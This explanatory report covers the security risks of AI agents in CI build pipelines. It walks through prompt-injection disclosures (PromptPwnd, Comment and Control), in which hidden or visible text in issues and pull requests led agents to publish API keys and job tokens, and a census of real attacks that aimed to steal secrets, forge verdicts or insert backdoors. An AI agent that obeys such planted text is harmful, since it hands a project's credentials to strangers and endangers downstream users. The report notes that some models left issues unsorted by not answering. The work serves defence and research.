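# Security risks of AI agents that follow written instructions in CI pipelines

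## How an AI agent runs inside a build pipeline

A continuous integration (CI) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software when something happens in its repository, the shared store of the code and its history. Continuous integration is the practice of merging and testing small changes often. Pipeline steps used to be fixed commands, but many projects now also run AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through tools such as a command shell or the repository's interface. An agent may sort bug reports, review a proposed change, investigate a failed build or prepare a release, following instructions written in ordinary prose.

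Running an agent this way creates two security problems. First, a pipeline on a public project reads text that any stranger can write, and it holds credentials that can alter the project, so a stranger whose text redirects the agent gains some use of those credentials. Second, written instructions are less precise than code, so even an agent that nobody is attacking may take a vague instruction too far or do the same thing twice. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran attacks against live test pipelines, points out that a compromise in open-source software affects everyone downstream who uses what the project publishes.

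### Pipelines, runners and credentials

GitHub, the code-hosting service, has its own pipeline system called GitHub Actions. A project sets it up by writing workflows, which are files in the repository that specify which events start a pipeline run and which steps the run takes. An event can be a push of new code, a comment, a proposed change, or a new issue (a bug report or request on the project's public list). A timer or a person pressing a button can also start a run.

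According to GitHub's primer on Actions, a workflow groups its steps into jobs, and each job runs on a fresh temporary machine called a runner. Steps in one job run in order and share a disk, so later steps can use files that earlier steps left there. Because each job has its own machine, jobs pass results to each other as files called artifacts. A step either runs a shell command or calls an action, which is a ready-made component published for reuse. One such action, `actions/checkout`, copies the repository's code onto the runner.

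A run can hold two kinds of credential: a job token and stored secrets. The job token, which GitHub calls `GITHUB_TOKEN`, is a temporary credential for acting on the repository. The workflow's author can limit what it permits, for example to reading the code and writing to issues. A stored secret is an encrypted value, such as a password or key, that the project keeps with GitHub and that a workflow passes to the steps that need it. It often gives access to something outside the repository, such as a deployment server or a paid service.

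GitLab, a rival host, has an equivalent called GitLab CI/CD and calls a proposed change a merge request. It sells agents for the same work. In November, GitLab (2026) published a walkthrough in which agents on its servers review every merge request as it arrives and start repairing a pipeline when it fails. GitLab lists a flat price of $0.25 per review, cheap enough to run on routine changes. It attributes each agent action to both the agent and the person who started it, and the agent can do only what both are permitted to do.

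### The two pull-request triggers

Outsiders cannot write to a project's repository. To contribute, they change the code in their own copy, called a fork, and ask the project to merge the result. GitHub calls this request a pull request, or a fork pull request when it comes from a fork. Maintainers want the pipeline to test the change before they spend time on it, but the change is a stranger's code and may include an altered workflow file.

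GitHub offers two triggers for this situation, and the choice between them determines whether an outsider's change can start a run that has access to secrets. GitHub explains the reasoning in *Securely using pull_request_target*. The `pull_request` trigger takes the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposal into the project. The outsider therefore controls even the list of steps, so GitHub restricts the run's privileges. The `pull_request_target` trigger takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, its main line of code. The run then follows only steps that the maintainers have accepted, so GitHub gives it real credentials.

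| For a fork pull request | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The trial merge, which the outsider controls | The default branch |
| Code that a plain checkout fetches | The trial merge | The default branch |
| Job token | Read-only | Can write |
| Stored secrets | None | Available |
| Waits for approval if the contributor is new | Yes, by default | No |

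The last row comes from *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, a guide by RunsOn, a company that sells runners. The row matters because the approval step is the only point where a person would look at a newcomer's change before anything runs.

The second trigger suits jobs that never execute the contributor's code, such as adding labels or posting a welcome message. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer who wants secrets available during testing has the job check out the fork and run its tests. The contributor controls that code, which now runs with the project's credentials. Security writers call this a "pwn request", and it has caused several supply-chain compromises.

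GitHub has restricted the `pull_request_target` trigger in stages. Since 8 December 2025, the trigger has always used the workflow on the default branch, a change GitHub announced in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could aim a pull request at a neglected branch that still carried an old, vulnerable workflow. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of the checkout action that refuses the common unsafe patterns unless the workflow's author overrides it. The largest change, which GitHub announced that November in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), would block the trigger in public repositories from 2 December unless a policy expressly allows it. GitHub had first planned the block for a month earlier. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

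AI agents give projects a new reason to use the privileged trigger, `pull_request_target`. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and reaching it often requires a key that the project stores as a secret. Workflows triggered by `pull_request` get no secrets when the pull request comes from a fork, so an agent that needs such a key cannot start. In their experiments, Isbarov and colleagues used the providers' published workflows unchanged except that they moved Google's from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that runs on fork pull requests would have the secrets. A maintainer who wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically has the same reason to switch.

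The December block covers only one trigger. Workflows that respond to comments can also have access to secrets, and GitHub's guide warns that the same mistake is possible with any event that runs a workflow with such access.

### Where the prose instructions come in

A procedure file is any plain-text file containing prose instructions for an agent. These instructions can enter a pipeline at three places, which differ in who can change the text and which version the agent receives.

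The simplest way to instruct an agent is to write a prompt directly in the workflow file. Anthropic publishes Claude Code Action for this purpose, OpenAI publishes Codex Action, and Google publishes Gemini CLI Action. A maintainer adds one of these actions as a step and writes the task alongside it. Some workflows also insert event fields into the prompt, such as the body of a pull request, so the model receives the maintainer's and the contributor's words as a single text. Because the prompt is part of the workflow file, the trigger determines which version runs. Under `pull_request_target` the prompt comes from the default branch, while under `pull_request` an outside contributor can rewrite it, though the rewritten version runs without secrets.

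GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project of GitHub Next and Microsoft Research, instead makes the prose the main document. The maintainer writes a file in Markdown, a simple text-formatting syntax, and puts it in the workflow folder. The file opens with a settings header, called frontmatter, that specifies the event that starts the run, the permissions, the tools and network addresses the agent can use, and the model provider. Another entry in the header, `safe-outputs`, lists the kinds of change the agent may request. The body below the header contains the agent's instructions in plain language. In the Issue Clarifier example from GitHub's *About Workflows*, the whole body is "Analyze the current issue and ask for additional details if the issue is unclear."

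GitHub Actions cannot run the Markdown file directly. A command-line tool compiles it into an ordinary workflow with the ending `.lock.yml`, and the maintainer commits both files. GitHub's *How They Work* calls the Markdown file the editable source of truth and lists four supported agents: GitHub Copilot and one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The lock file contains the settings but loads the prose afresh at each run. Going by that description, a maintainer can change what the agent sets out to do by editing a sentence, without changing the compiled permissions. The prose can also come from outside the project. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows* explains that a maintainer can import a finished workflow from a public catalogue and later pull in its author's updates. It advises doing so only from sources that the maintainer trusts and has reviewed.

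The third place is the repository's instruction files, which have names such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. A project uses them to record its conventions for any agent that works on the code, such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. The harness is the software around the model that loads its instructions, turns its requests into actions and applies restrictions. The workflow doesn't have to mention the instruction files, because the harness looks for them by name in the checked-out code and treats their contents as instructions from the operator. It loads whichever version the checkout fetched, which can come from an outsider's pull request.

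Isbarov and colleagues searched public code on GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Gemini CLI Action. One repository may hold several of these files, some may never run, and this kind of search cannot determine how many a stranger can trigger. Still, the counts are high enough to establish that running AI agents in build pipelines is common well beyond the companies that promote it.

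GitHub released the newer GitHub Agentic Workflows in public preview on 11 June 2026, with endorsements from the car retailer Carvana and from Marks & Spencer but no usage figures (GitHub, 2026). It became generally available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Its agents have read-only access by default, but InfoQ cautions that the protections depend on how each project configures its workflows (*GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls*, 2026).

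### One run, from issue to comment

Suppose a project has installed the Issue Clarifier and nobody involved means any harm. Microsoft Research's *Safe Agentic Automation* also uses the Issue Clarifier as an example.

1. A user with no role in the project opens an issue. It says that exporting a report fails, and nothing more. The user wrote this text and needed no authority from the project to post it.

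2. GitHub registers the event, finds the workflow on the default branch and starts a runner. The maintainers wrote the settings and the compiler generated the workflow from them. From here on the run uses the project's authority, although a stranger's act set it going.

3. The harness starts in a container, a sealed-off environment on the runner, and assembles the model's first input. This includes the maintainers' sentence about unclear issues, descriptions of the tools, and the contents of a repository instruction file if the harness finds one. All of this text comes from people whom the project has chosen to trust.

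4. The model has no direct access to GitHub. It produces a tool call, a structured request to read the issue, and the harness carries the request out with the read-only job token. The harness then adds the result to the model's input. The user's words now stand in the same input as the maintainers', and it was the project's authority that fetched them.

5. The model requests a search of the code for the export function, and then a page of the documentation. Past contributors wrote both, and the read-only token pays for both lookups. They show that the program exports to two formats through separate code.

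6. The model composes a comment that asks the user which format failed and in which version. The wording is the model's, though it draws on what the maintainers, the contributors and the user each wrote. The agent cannot post the comment, because its token cannot write. It can only submit a structured request to have it posted.

7. A separate job, which does hold write permission, checks that the settings header allows a comment and that an automated scan has found nothing suspicious in it. Then it posts the comment. The words are still the model's, and the authority is the project's.

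Many other set-ups combine the last two steps. Isbarov and colleagues describe agents that hold the job token themselves, run shell commands on the runner and post their own comments. The harmless run would look the same to the user, with the same comment under the same issue, but the agent could have done more because it held the token.

### The same task as a fixed script

A conventional workflow could do a cruder version of this job. A script might search each new issue for a line that begins with "Version" and, if it finds none, post a stock request for the version number. It would post that request even if the user had given the version in the middle of a sentence. But the script runs the same commands and posts the same text whenever it is given the same issue, and a reviewer who reads it beforehand can list everything it might do.

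An agent could handle that sentence, which is why projects use agents. The KDnuggets tutorial illustrates the difference with review rules. A script can require a security review for any change to the login folder, while an agent can try to flag whatever looks sensitive, which a person previously had to do each time. But the maintainer no longer has a fixed list of commands. The model chooses them during the run based on what it has read so far, so two runs on the same issue may open different files and ask different questions. A reviewer can learn the agent's aim from the written instructions, but the limits on what it can do have to come from the settings, the tools and the token.

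Agents can respond consistently to the same attack. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attack scenarios five times, and on GitHub Actions all five runs of a scenario gave the same outcome. They measured only whether an attack succeeded or failed, so the agent's wording may well vary even when the outcome doesn't. But an attacker who finds a text that works can reasonably expect it to work again.

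After a run, a maintainer may struggle to find out why an agent did what it did. GitHub's primer lists logs of the agent's reasoning among the advantages of Agentic Workflows. But the KDnuggets tutorial, which describes the preview, reports that the only real way to investigate an unexpected decision was to read the ordinary logs, which gave no structured account of the agent's reasons.

### Prompt injection

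Scripts have long been vulnerable to hostile input too. If a workflow pastes a pull request's title into a shell command, a contributor can word the title so that the shell executes part of it. The workflow's author can prevent this by passing the title as a variable, which the shell treats as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equally dependable safeguard, because the instructions and the material to work on are both prose and arrive in one input.

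Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of its operator's. In the run above, this could happen at the fourth step. If the user's issue had contained a sentence telling the agent to do something other than ask a clarifying question, the model would have received that sentence alongside the maintainers' instructions. The attack succeeds only if the agent acts on the sentence, in which case it uses the project's authority to do what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need a password or have to break encryption, and only has to post text where the public may do so. Isbarov and colleagues observe that leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in the body of an issue or pull request. Even so, at least one high-severity attack succeeded against each of the four providers' agents that they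 tested, in the configurations they tried. The most consequential of those attacks used repository instruction files, which the harness presents to the model as the operator's own instructions.

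## Hostile text in issues, pull requests and comments

In prompt-to-agent injection, untrusted text reaches an agent's prompt and the agent itself carries out an unwanted action. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They assume an attacker who can open issues, send pull requests and post comments, but cannot change the workflow files, the repository's settings or its secrets. They also assume that nobody has broken into GitHub, the runner or a maintainer's account. If the agent only writes output and a later step of the workflow acts on it, they call the attack prompt-to-script injection.

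Script injection, the older attack, needs text that an interpreter such as the shell will accept as valid code. In June 2026 an automated AI testing tool from the security company Wiz found that anyone could run commands on the runner of a public Snowflake repository by opening an issue with a specially written title. *How Copilot Created & Red Agent Found a CI/CD Bug* (Nagli, 2026) traces the flaw to a change that GitHub's AI tool Copilot Autofix had co-written five days earlier. The shell executed the title directly, so the attack did not need a model to read it.

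Passing the title as a variable, the usual fix, does nothing to prevent prompt injection. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 disclosure from the security company Aikido, describes a Google workflow that already passed issue titles and bodies as variables. The model still received the attacker's words and acted on them.

Prompt injection works the same way on a chatbot, but the attacker usually gains less. An attacker can make a chatbot without tools give its user a biased or false answer, but the chatbot has no repository credentials, so it cannot edit an issue or publish a key. Someone also has to be using the chatbot when the hostile text arrives. An agent in a pipeline often has a job token with write access, and the attacker can start the agent by posting.

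### Five premises and their countermeasures

A stranger can redirect such an agent only if five conditions all hold, and each countermeasure is meant to prevent one of them.

1. Anyone may write an issue. A project could accept issues only from people it knows, but it would then lose the bug reports that its public tracker exists to collect.

2. The event starts the agent automatically. A check on who caused the event attacks this premise. According to Daelman, Claude Code Action and Codex Action by default run only for users with write permission, and each has a setting that admits everybody. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions that turned up in a search for AI-assisted ones and found an explicit check of this kind in only 21. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since only 160 of the 1,033 were agents and 301 used no language model at all. Still, a triage agent that ignores outsiders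 cannot sort outsiders' issues, so maintainers have a reason to switch the check off.

3. The text enters the prompt. A workflow can leave the text out or filter it first. One filter removes HTML comments, which GitHub never displays to people reading an issue but which an agent receives with the raw text. It has no effect on an instruction that stands in plain view.

4. The model cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Developers train models to resist, and workflow authors put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, took both precautions with their prompts when they used models to sort hostile text. Such measures lower the attacker's chances without giving the model a firm boundary.

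5. The agent can act. A project can withhold the shell, keep secrets away from the job and narrow the token. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent which labels issues needs to read issues and add labels, and has no use for a token that can push code. The attacker may still get a wrong label applied.

A maintainer can change the trigger, the prompt and the permissions by editing the workflow, but has little influence over how well the model distinguishes instructions from data. The lists of remedies from Daelman and from Nakibly and Babo both begin with limits on what the agent can do, the only kind of defence that still works after the model has followed hostile instructions.

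### PromptPwnd

Aikido found several GitHub and GitLab workflows that inserted the text of an issue, pull request or commit message directly into an agent's prompt. In each workflow, the agent held a privileged token and had tools for editing issues or running shell commands.

Daelman names four affected tools, which are not equally exposed. Aikido attacked only Gemini CLI in detail. Claude Code becomes vulnerable to outsiders when a maintainer switches off the check for write permission. Codex becomes vulnerable only if the maintainer also changes a safety setting that is secure by default. GitHub AI Inference is a simpler service for calling a model, and its danger comes from an option that connects the model to GitHub's own tools under a privileged token.

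Aikido demonstrated the attack in detail on the workflow that sorted issues in Google's own Gemini CLI repository. The researchers made a private copy of the repository, supplied test credentials and submitted a false bug report containing text that posed as instructions from the project. The agent followed those instructions and wrote its Gemini key and job token into the body of the issue, which anyone could have read on a public project. The agent could also access a Google Cloud credential. Daelman says the same approach could have leaked it, but he doesn't report having done so. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

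The claim about large companies is supported by much less evidence. Daelman writes that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies and that early signs point to many more. He doesn't name them or explain how Aikido counted them, and he adds that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths and that some of the attacks require a collaborator's permissions. The Decoder attributed the figure to Aikido's tests, but the only tests Daelman describes concern Google's workflow and Claude Code. Aikido may have counted companies only because their workflows matched the pattern. It also sells a scanner for the problem. Wang and colleagues' later survey of 13,392 workflows is a better guide to how common the pattern is.

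### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks on three products that run on GitHub Actions. He called the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers usually use to direct hijacked machines. This method needs no such server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials. The details below come mainly from Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

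| Product | Where the hostile text stood | Credentials exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key, job token | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid a bounty |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | Paid $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden comment in an issue | Four, including the job token and a Copilot token | Called it a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500 |

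Claude Code Security Review placed the pull request's title in its system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the operator's instructions. Its agent then published credentials as if they were security findings. SecurityWeek adds that the credentials could instead appear in the run's log.

According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, the hostile text was hidden in the Copilot Agent attack but visible in the Anthropic and Google cases. A maintainer saw an ordinary issue and assigned it to the agent. A check on who started the agent would have passed, because the maintainer was allowed to start it and only the text came from a stranger. Guan also got past three protections that GitHub had built around the running agent.

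Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, and how well they would work on other projects depends on how each project triggers its agent. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a press report, notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from fork pull requests, so under the plain `pull_request` trigger, a stranger who put hostile text in a pull request's title would have no stored key to steal. That restriction does not apply to attacks through issues.

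Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions*, a Ukrainian article that relays The Register, reports that all three vendors confirmed the flaws and paid, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier administrators use to track known vulnerabilities. Guan criticised this, saying that some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out. He also expects the attack to work on other agents, such as Slack bots and agents that deploy software, which is plausible given the shared design but is a prediction, not a test result.

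### Passing only the issue number

A maintainer who has read about PromptPwnd might remove the issue's title and body from the prompt and pass only the issue number. GitHub assigns the number, so it cannot contain an instruction, and the maintainers wrote the rest of the prompt.

But the agent cannot label an issue from its number alone. It has to fetch the issue with a tool, as the Issue Clarifier did, so the hostile text only arrives one step later. Daelman reports that in Aikido's tests of Claude Code, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged job token if the workflow let outsiders trigger it, even when Claude had fetched the text with its own tools. Levi reported in *GitLost* (2026) that a crafted public issue could make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system the Issue Clarifier used, reveal data from private repositories in the same organisation.

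The change helps somewhat. The harness can now distinguish text returned by a tool from text written by the maintainers, and a developer can filter the tool's text as it is returned. The model also receives the text as a lookup result, which is a stronger cue to treat it as data.

However, the vulnerability becomes harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' scanner follows fields such as the issue's title from the triggering event into the prompt. Here the only field to follow is a number, so a scanner that works this way could miss the vulnerability.

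An agent that fetches a whole issue thread also reads comments from people other than the issue's author, so a check on the author doesn't cover everything the model reads. The agent receives the issue as it stands when fetched. If the author edits it after a maintainer approves it but before the agent fetches it, the agent works from text that the maintainer never saw.

### Attempts in the wild

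The security company Radware found 83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and pull requests, aimed at 61 repositories. Someone posted most of the items within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026, each with a shell command inside an HTML comment. The commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code, so this was script injection and needed no AI agent. Radware found signs that commands had run in two cases, but could not tell whether any code had been altered. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) sets out the details from The Register's report. Readers of a November 2026 post about the commands, by a developer writing as rulestack, could easily think AI agents were the target, because the post carries an AI tag and belongs to a series about running an autonomous agent.

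In late February and early March 2026, an automated campaign called hackerbot-claw attacked targets that included AI agents. Robinson (2026) warned in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for open-source projects, that the campaign had already compromised several prominent ones. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who found its malicious contributions in two of Datadog's repositories, describe the attacker as an AI agent designed to target GitHub Actions and workflows that use language models. But four of the five techniques daily.dev lists exploit ordinary workflow flaws, so the campaign's successes are weak evidence of the risk from prompt injection in particular. Clinejection is a more direct example, because hostile text in an issue was the first step in exploiting a chain of flaws that allowed an unauthorised package release.

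Nakibly (Radware and the Technion) and Babo (Radware) looked specifically for attacks on agents. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments addressed to AI agents. The set included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. They used models to narrow the candidates, removed text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

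The reviewers found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. The models had labelled 1,019 of the hand-reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of those labels were right. The reviewers excluded 30 payloads aimed at ordinary workflows, the type of attack described in the November post.

The attacks were rare, but many were tailored to their targets. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorted issues, and 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, and so had probably studied the workflow.

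Nakibly and Babo divide the attacks by goal. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it should pass. The other 16 tried to make the agent do some other task for the attacker, but 11 of these were copies of one bait issue. A single account had posted them in its own repositories to collect stars and followers from any agents that picked them up. In another of the 16, a player of a small Discord game asked for a new command and included a request for a million points. The game's owner had a coding agent that built whatever features users asked for, so the attacker only had to describe a backdoor as a feature.

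Some of the 43 may be the work of researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo still count these six as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. The total is a lower bound, as the census includes only a small sample of comments and covers only hidden text. It would have missed the visible injections that Guan used against Anthropic's and Google's products.

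To estimate how many attempts worked, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models, using imitation tools that recorded the models' requests without executing them. Four models never obeyed. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, wholly or partly obeyed eight attacks, seven of which targeted triage agents. A small, fast model is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so triage agents are likely to use the kind of model that obeyed. Each model gave only one response to each attack, and the prompts only approximated those of real projects. Isbarov and colleagues tested under more realistic conditions by triggering real workflow runs.

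Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none for 16. This stopped the attacks but also left those issues unsorted.

Hostile text tends to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that later searches old issues can still read it.

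When the researchers removed HTML comments from the replayed items, no model obeyed any of the attacks. But most hidden text addressed to agents is legitimate, and projects that removed all HTML comments would lose it too. Of the 2,281 such texts in the census, 1,519 came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a marker showing that an agent has claimed a task. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps its own.

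The same check should apply to markers, since anyone who can comment can type one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, but they did not examine whether the programs and agents that read these markers verify who wrote them.

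## Agent output that later steps obey

In prompt-to-script injection, untrusted text shapes a model's output, and a later, ordinary step of the workflow acts on that output. That step might apply a label, post a comment or run a command. In the attacks described so far, the agent did the damage itself, as when the agent in Aikido's PromptPwnd demonstration wrote its own credentials into an issue.

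An attacker can exploit a model that has no tools if a later step acts on its output. Suppose a workflow uses a model to check whether a pull request only corrects spelling, and a script merges the pull request if the model outputs "yes". The model has no token or shell, so it cannot merge anything itself. But even if the script works as intended, a contributor can get other code merged by writing text that leads the model to output a false "yes".

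Microsoft (2026) describes the same sequence in AI-powered workflows from different vendors: an event brings in text that a stranger controls, the workflow puts it into a prompt, and something acts on the model's output. Security writers call the general flaw improper output handling. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, defines it as a failure to sanitise a model's output before passing it to another component. Browsers and databases have long executed text they should have treated as data, and language models add to the problem because other programs often use their output automatically.

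### The issue-labelling workflow

Wang and colleagues illustrate both kinds of injection with a simplified version of a workflow from openai/codex, the public repository of OpenAI's Codex coding agent. The workflow uses two jobs to label new issues.

1. Somebody opens an issue, which starts the first job. The workflow's settings admit everyone, not only users with write access.
2. The workflow inserts the issue's title and body into a prompt that asks Codex to choose labels and return them as JSON, a text format for structured data.
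3. Codex writes its answer, and the first job hands that answer on as its output.
4. The second job extracts the labels from the answer and runs a GitHub command that adds each one to the issue.

The prompt-to-agent path ends at the second step, when the stranger's text reaches an agent that has tools. The agent may misuse those tools before it answers. The prompt-to-script path continues to the fourth step, where a script that can change the issue receives a list of labels influenced by the stranger's text.

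A fuller copy of the file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, limits the damage in several ways. The first job's token can only read the code. The second job can write to issues but doesn't run a model. It takes the issue number from the event, so the model's answer can affect only the issue that started the run. It also passes each label to the command as a single piece of data, which the shell does not execute.

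An attacker who uses the prompt-to-script path can therefore get their own issue mislabeled. This wastes a maintainer's time and may send the report to the wrong people, but anyone with the right permission can correct the label in seconds.

A label is more useful to an attacker if another workflow treats it as permission. Wang and colleagues list trusted labels among the checks that projects use to decide when an agent may run. Projects that rely on this check assume that a maintainer applied the label. If a labelling job can apply the same label, an outsider may be able to obtain it through the model. The prompt in OpenAI's file gives the model 24 labels to choose from, but the second job tries to add whatever labels the model names without checking them against that list.

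### From a wrong label to a shell command

Google's Gemini CLI Action came with an example workflow that relied on the model for issue numbers as well as labels. On a schedule, it sent Gemini the numbers, titles and bodies of a batch of issues and asked for a list of issue numbers with the labels for each. A second job then set those labels. The workflow checked the labels but not whether the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so a hostile issue could cause the second job to relabel some other issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw.

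The consequences are much worse when the output becomes part of a shell command. GitHub's public collection of starter workflows included one that summarised each new issue. It sent the issue's title and body to AI Inference, GitHub's action for calling a model, and the next step posted the answer as a comment. That step inserted the answer into the text of a shell command. Because GitHub makes this substitution before the shell reads the command, the shell could run part of the summary as commands. The step also held a job token with permission to write to issues.

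AI Inference returned only text in this workflow, but a stranger who could influence the summary might run commands on the project's runner. The attacker is not limited to effects the maintainer foresaw, such as adding a label, because a shell can do anything the runner and its credentials allow.

As with script injection, the fix is to pass the answer as a variable. The old template already defined a suitable variable, but the command did not use it. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026. A stranger can still influence what the comment says, but the shell no longer executes it. The correction did not reach projects that had already copied the file, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still had the old version.

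GitHub's usage example for AI Inference pasted the model's response straight into a shell command. The example was harmless because its prompt was a fixed greeting and a person had to start the run. But a maintainer who copied it and put an issue's text into the prompt would have created a command injection flaw.

### How TaintAWI finds these paths

Wang and colleagues built a program called TaintAWI to find both kinds of injection, which they together call agentic workflow injection (AWI). The program uses three lists to analyze workflow files without running them. It applies taint analysis, a standard technique that marks every value an attacker can influence as tainted and follows it to the places where it could do harm.

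- **Sources** are the values that outsiders can write. They include the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, branch names and commit messages.
- **Sinks** are the places where an outsider's influence takes effect. For prompt-to-agent injection, a sink is the prompt input of an agent. For prompt-to-script injection, it is a later operation that changes something, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code.
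- **Guards** are checks that keep outsiders from reaching the agent, such as a list of permitted users or a condition on who wrote the comment. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts doesn't count, because the model reads it together with the hostile text.

To compile these lists, the researchers had to know which inputs of each AI action are prompts and which outputs come from the model. They used a language model to extract this from the documentation and settings of 1,033 actions. When they checked 100 records by hand, they agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

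TaintAWI then turns each workflow into a dependency graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*cf, *E*df, *α*). The nodes *V* are values and steps. The control-flow edges *E*cf record what can run after what, and the data-flow edges *E*df record which value can pass into which. The element *α* stores details about each node, such as the job it belongs to. Some edges cross between jobs, which lets TaintAWI follow Codex's answer from the first job to the second.

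Write τ(*v*) = ⊤ if the value *v* is tainted, and *u* ⇝ *v* if data can flow from *u* to *v*. TaintAWI applies five rules:

1. If *u* is a source, then τ(*u*) = ⊤.
2. If τ(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* ⇝ *v*, then τ(*v*) = ⊤.
3. If τ(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* is a prompt input of an agent, there is a prompt-to-agent path.
4. If τ(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* is a prompt input of any AI action, then τ(*v*) = ⊤ for every output *v* of that action.
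5. If *v* is a tainted output of an AI action, *v* ⇝ *w*, and *w* is a sensitive later operation, there is a prompt-to-script path.

TaintAWI's fourth rule assumes that anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its answer. Ordinary taint analysis follows copies of a value, so it misses an issue's influence when the model returns "bug" without copying any of the issue's text. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since a model may ignore hostile text, but without it TaintAWI finds none of the prompt-to-script cases.

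Finally, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider can reach the path. It looks at the workflow's triggers, the conditions on each job and step, and the action's list of permitted users. A list that admits everyone doesn't count as a guard. In the codex example, anyone can open an issue and the settings admit every user, so TaintAWI reports both paths.

### The survey

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported running TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow called at least one of the AI actions they had collected. The analysis took about 12 minutes and found a path from an outsider's text to a sink in 881 workflows. A guard blocked the path in 362 of them, and TaintAWI reported the other 519.

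The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Those 496 were just under 4% of the workflows they had scanned. Of these, 103 had a prompt-to-agent path, 419 had a prompt-to-script path, and 26 had both. The text came from an issue's title or body in 429 cases. Other people had already reported 153 of the flaws, which remained unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown.

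Most of the effective guards came with the action. Of the 362 guarded workflows, 306 relied only on a check built into the action, 27 relied only on a condition written by the workflow's author, and 29 had both. Because maintainers seldom add checks, a workflow's security depends heavily on the action's defaults, yet very few actions offer a check on the caller. A comparison of four widely used actions shows how much these defaults may matter.

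| Action | Workflows that call it | Cases judged exploitable | Built-in check on the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | Yes |
| AI Inference | 795 | 393 | No |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | Yes |
| Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | No |

About half of the workflows that called AI Inference were exploitable, compared with one in 400 of those that called Claude Code Action. AI Inference's lack of a built-in check can't explain the whole difference, because projects used it for different jobs and many copied the flawed summary template. But the two actions with a built-in check had a much lower share of exploitable workflows than the two without one.

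Wang and colleagues also ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Two of them, Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's OpenGrep rules, look for dangerous patterns in AI workflows. The other two, ARGUS and CodeQL, are general taint analysers, and the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts.

| Scanner | Alerts | Prompt-to-agent cases found (of 103) | Prompt-to-script cases found (of 419) |
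|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 0 |
| OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 0 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 103 | 419 |

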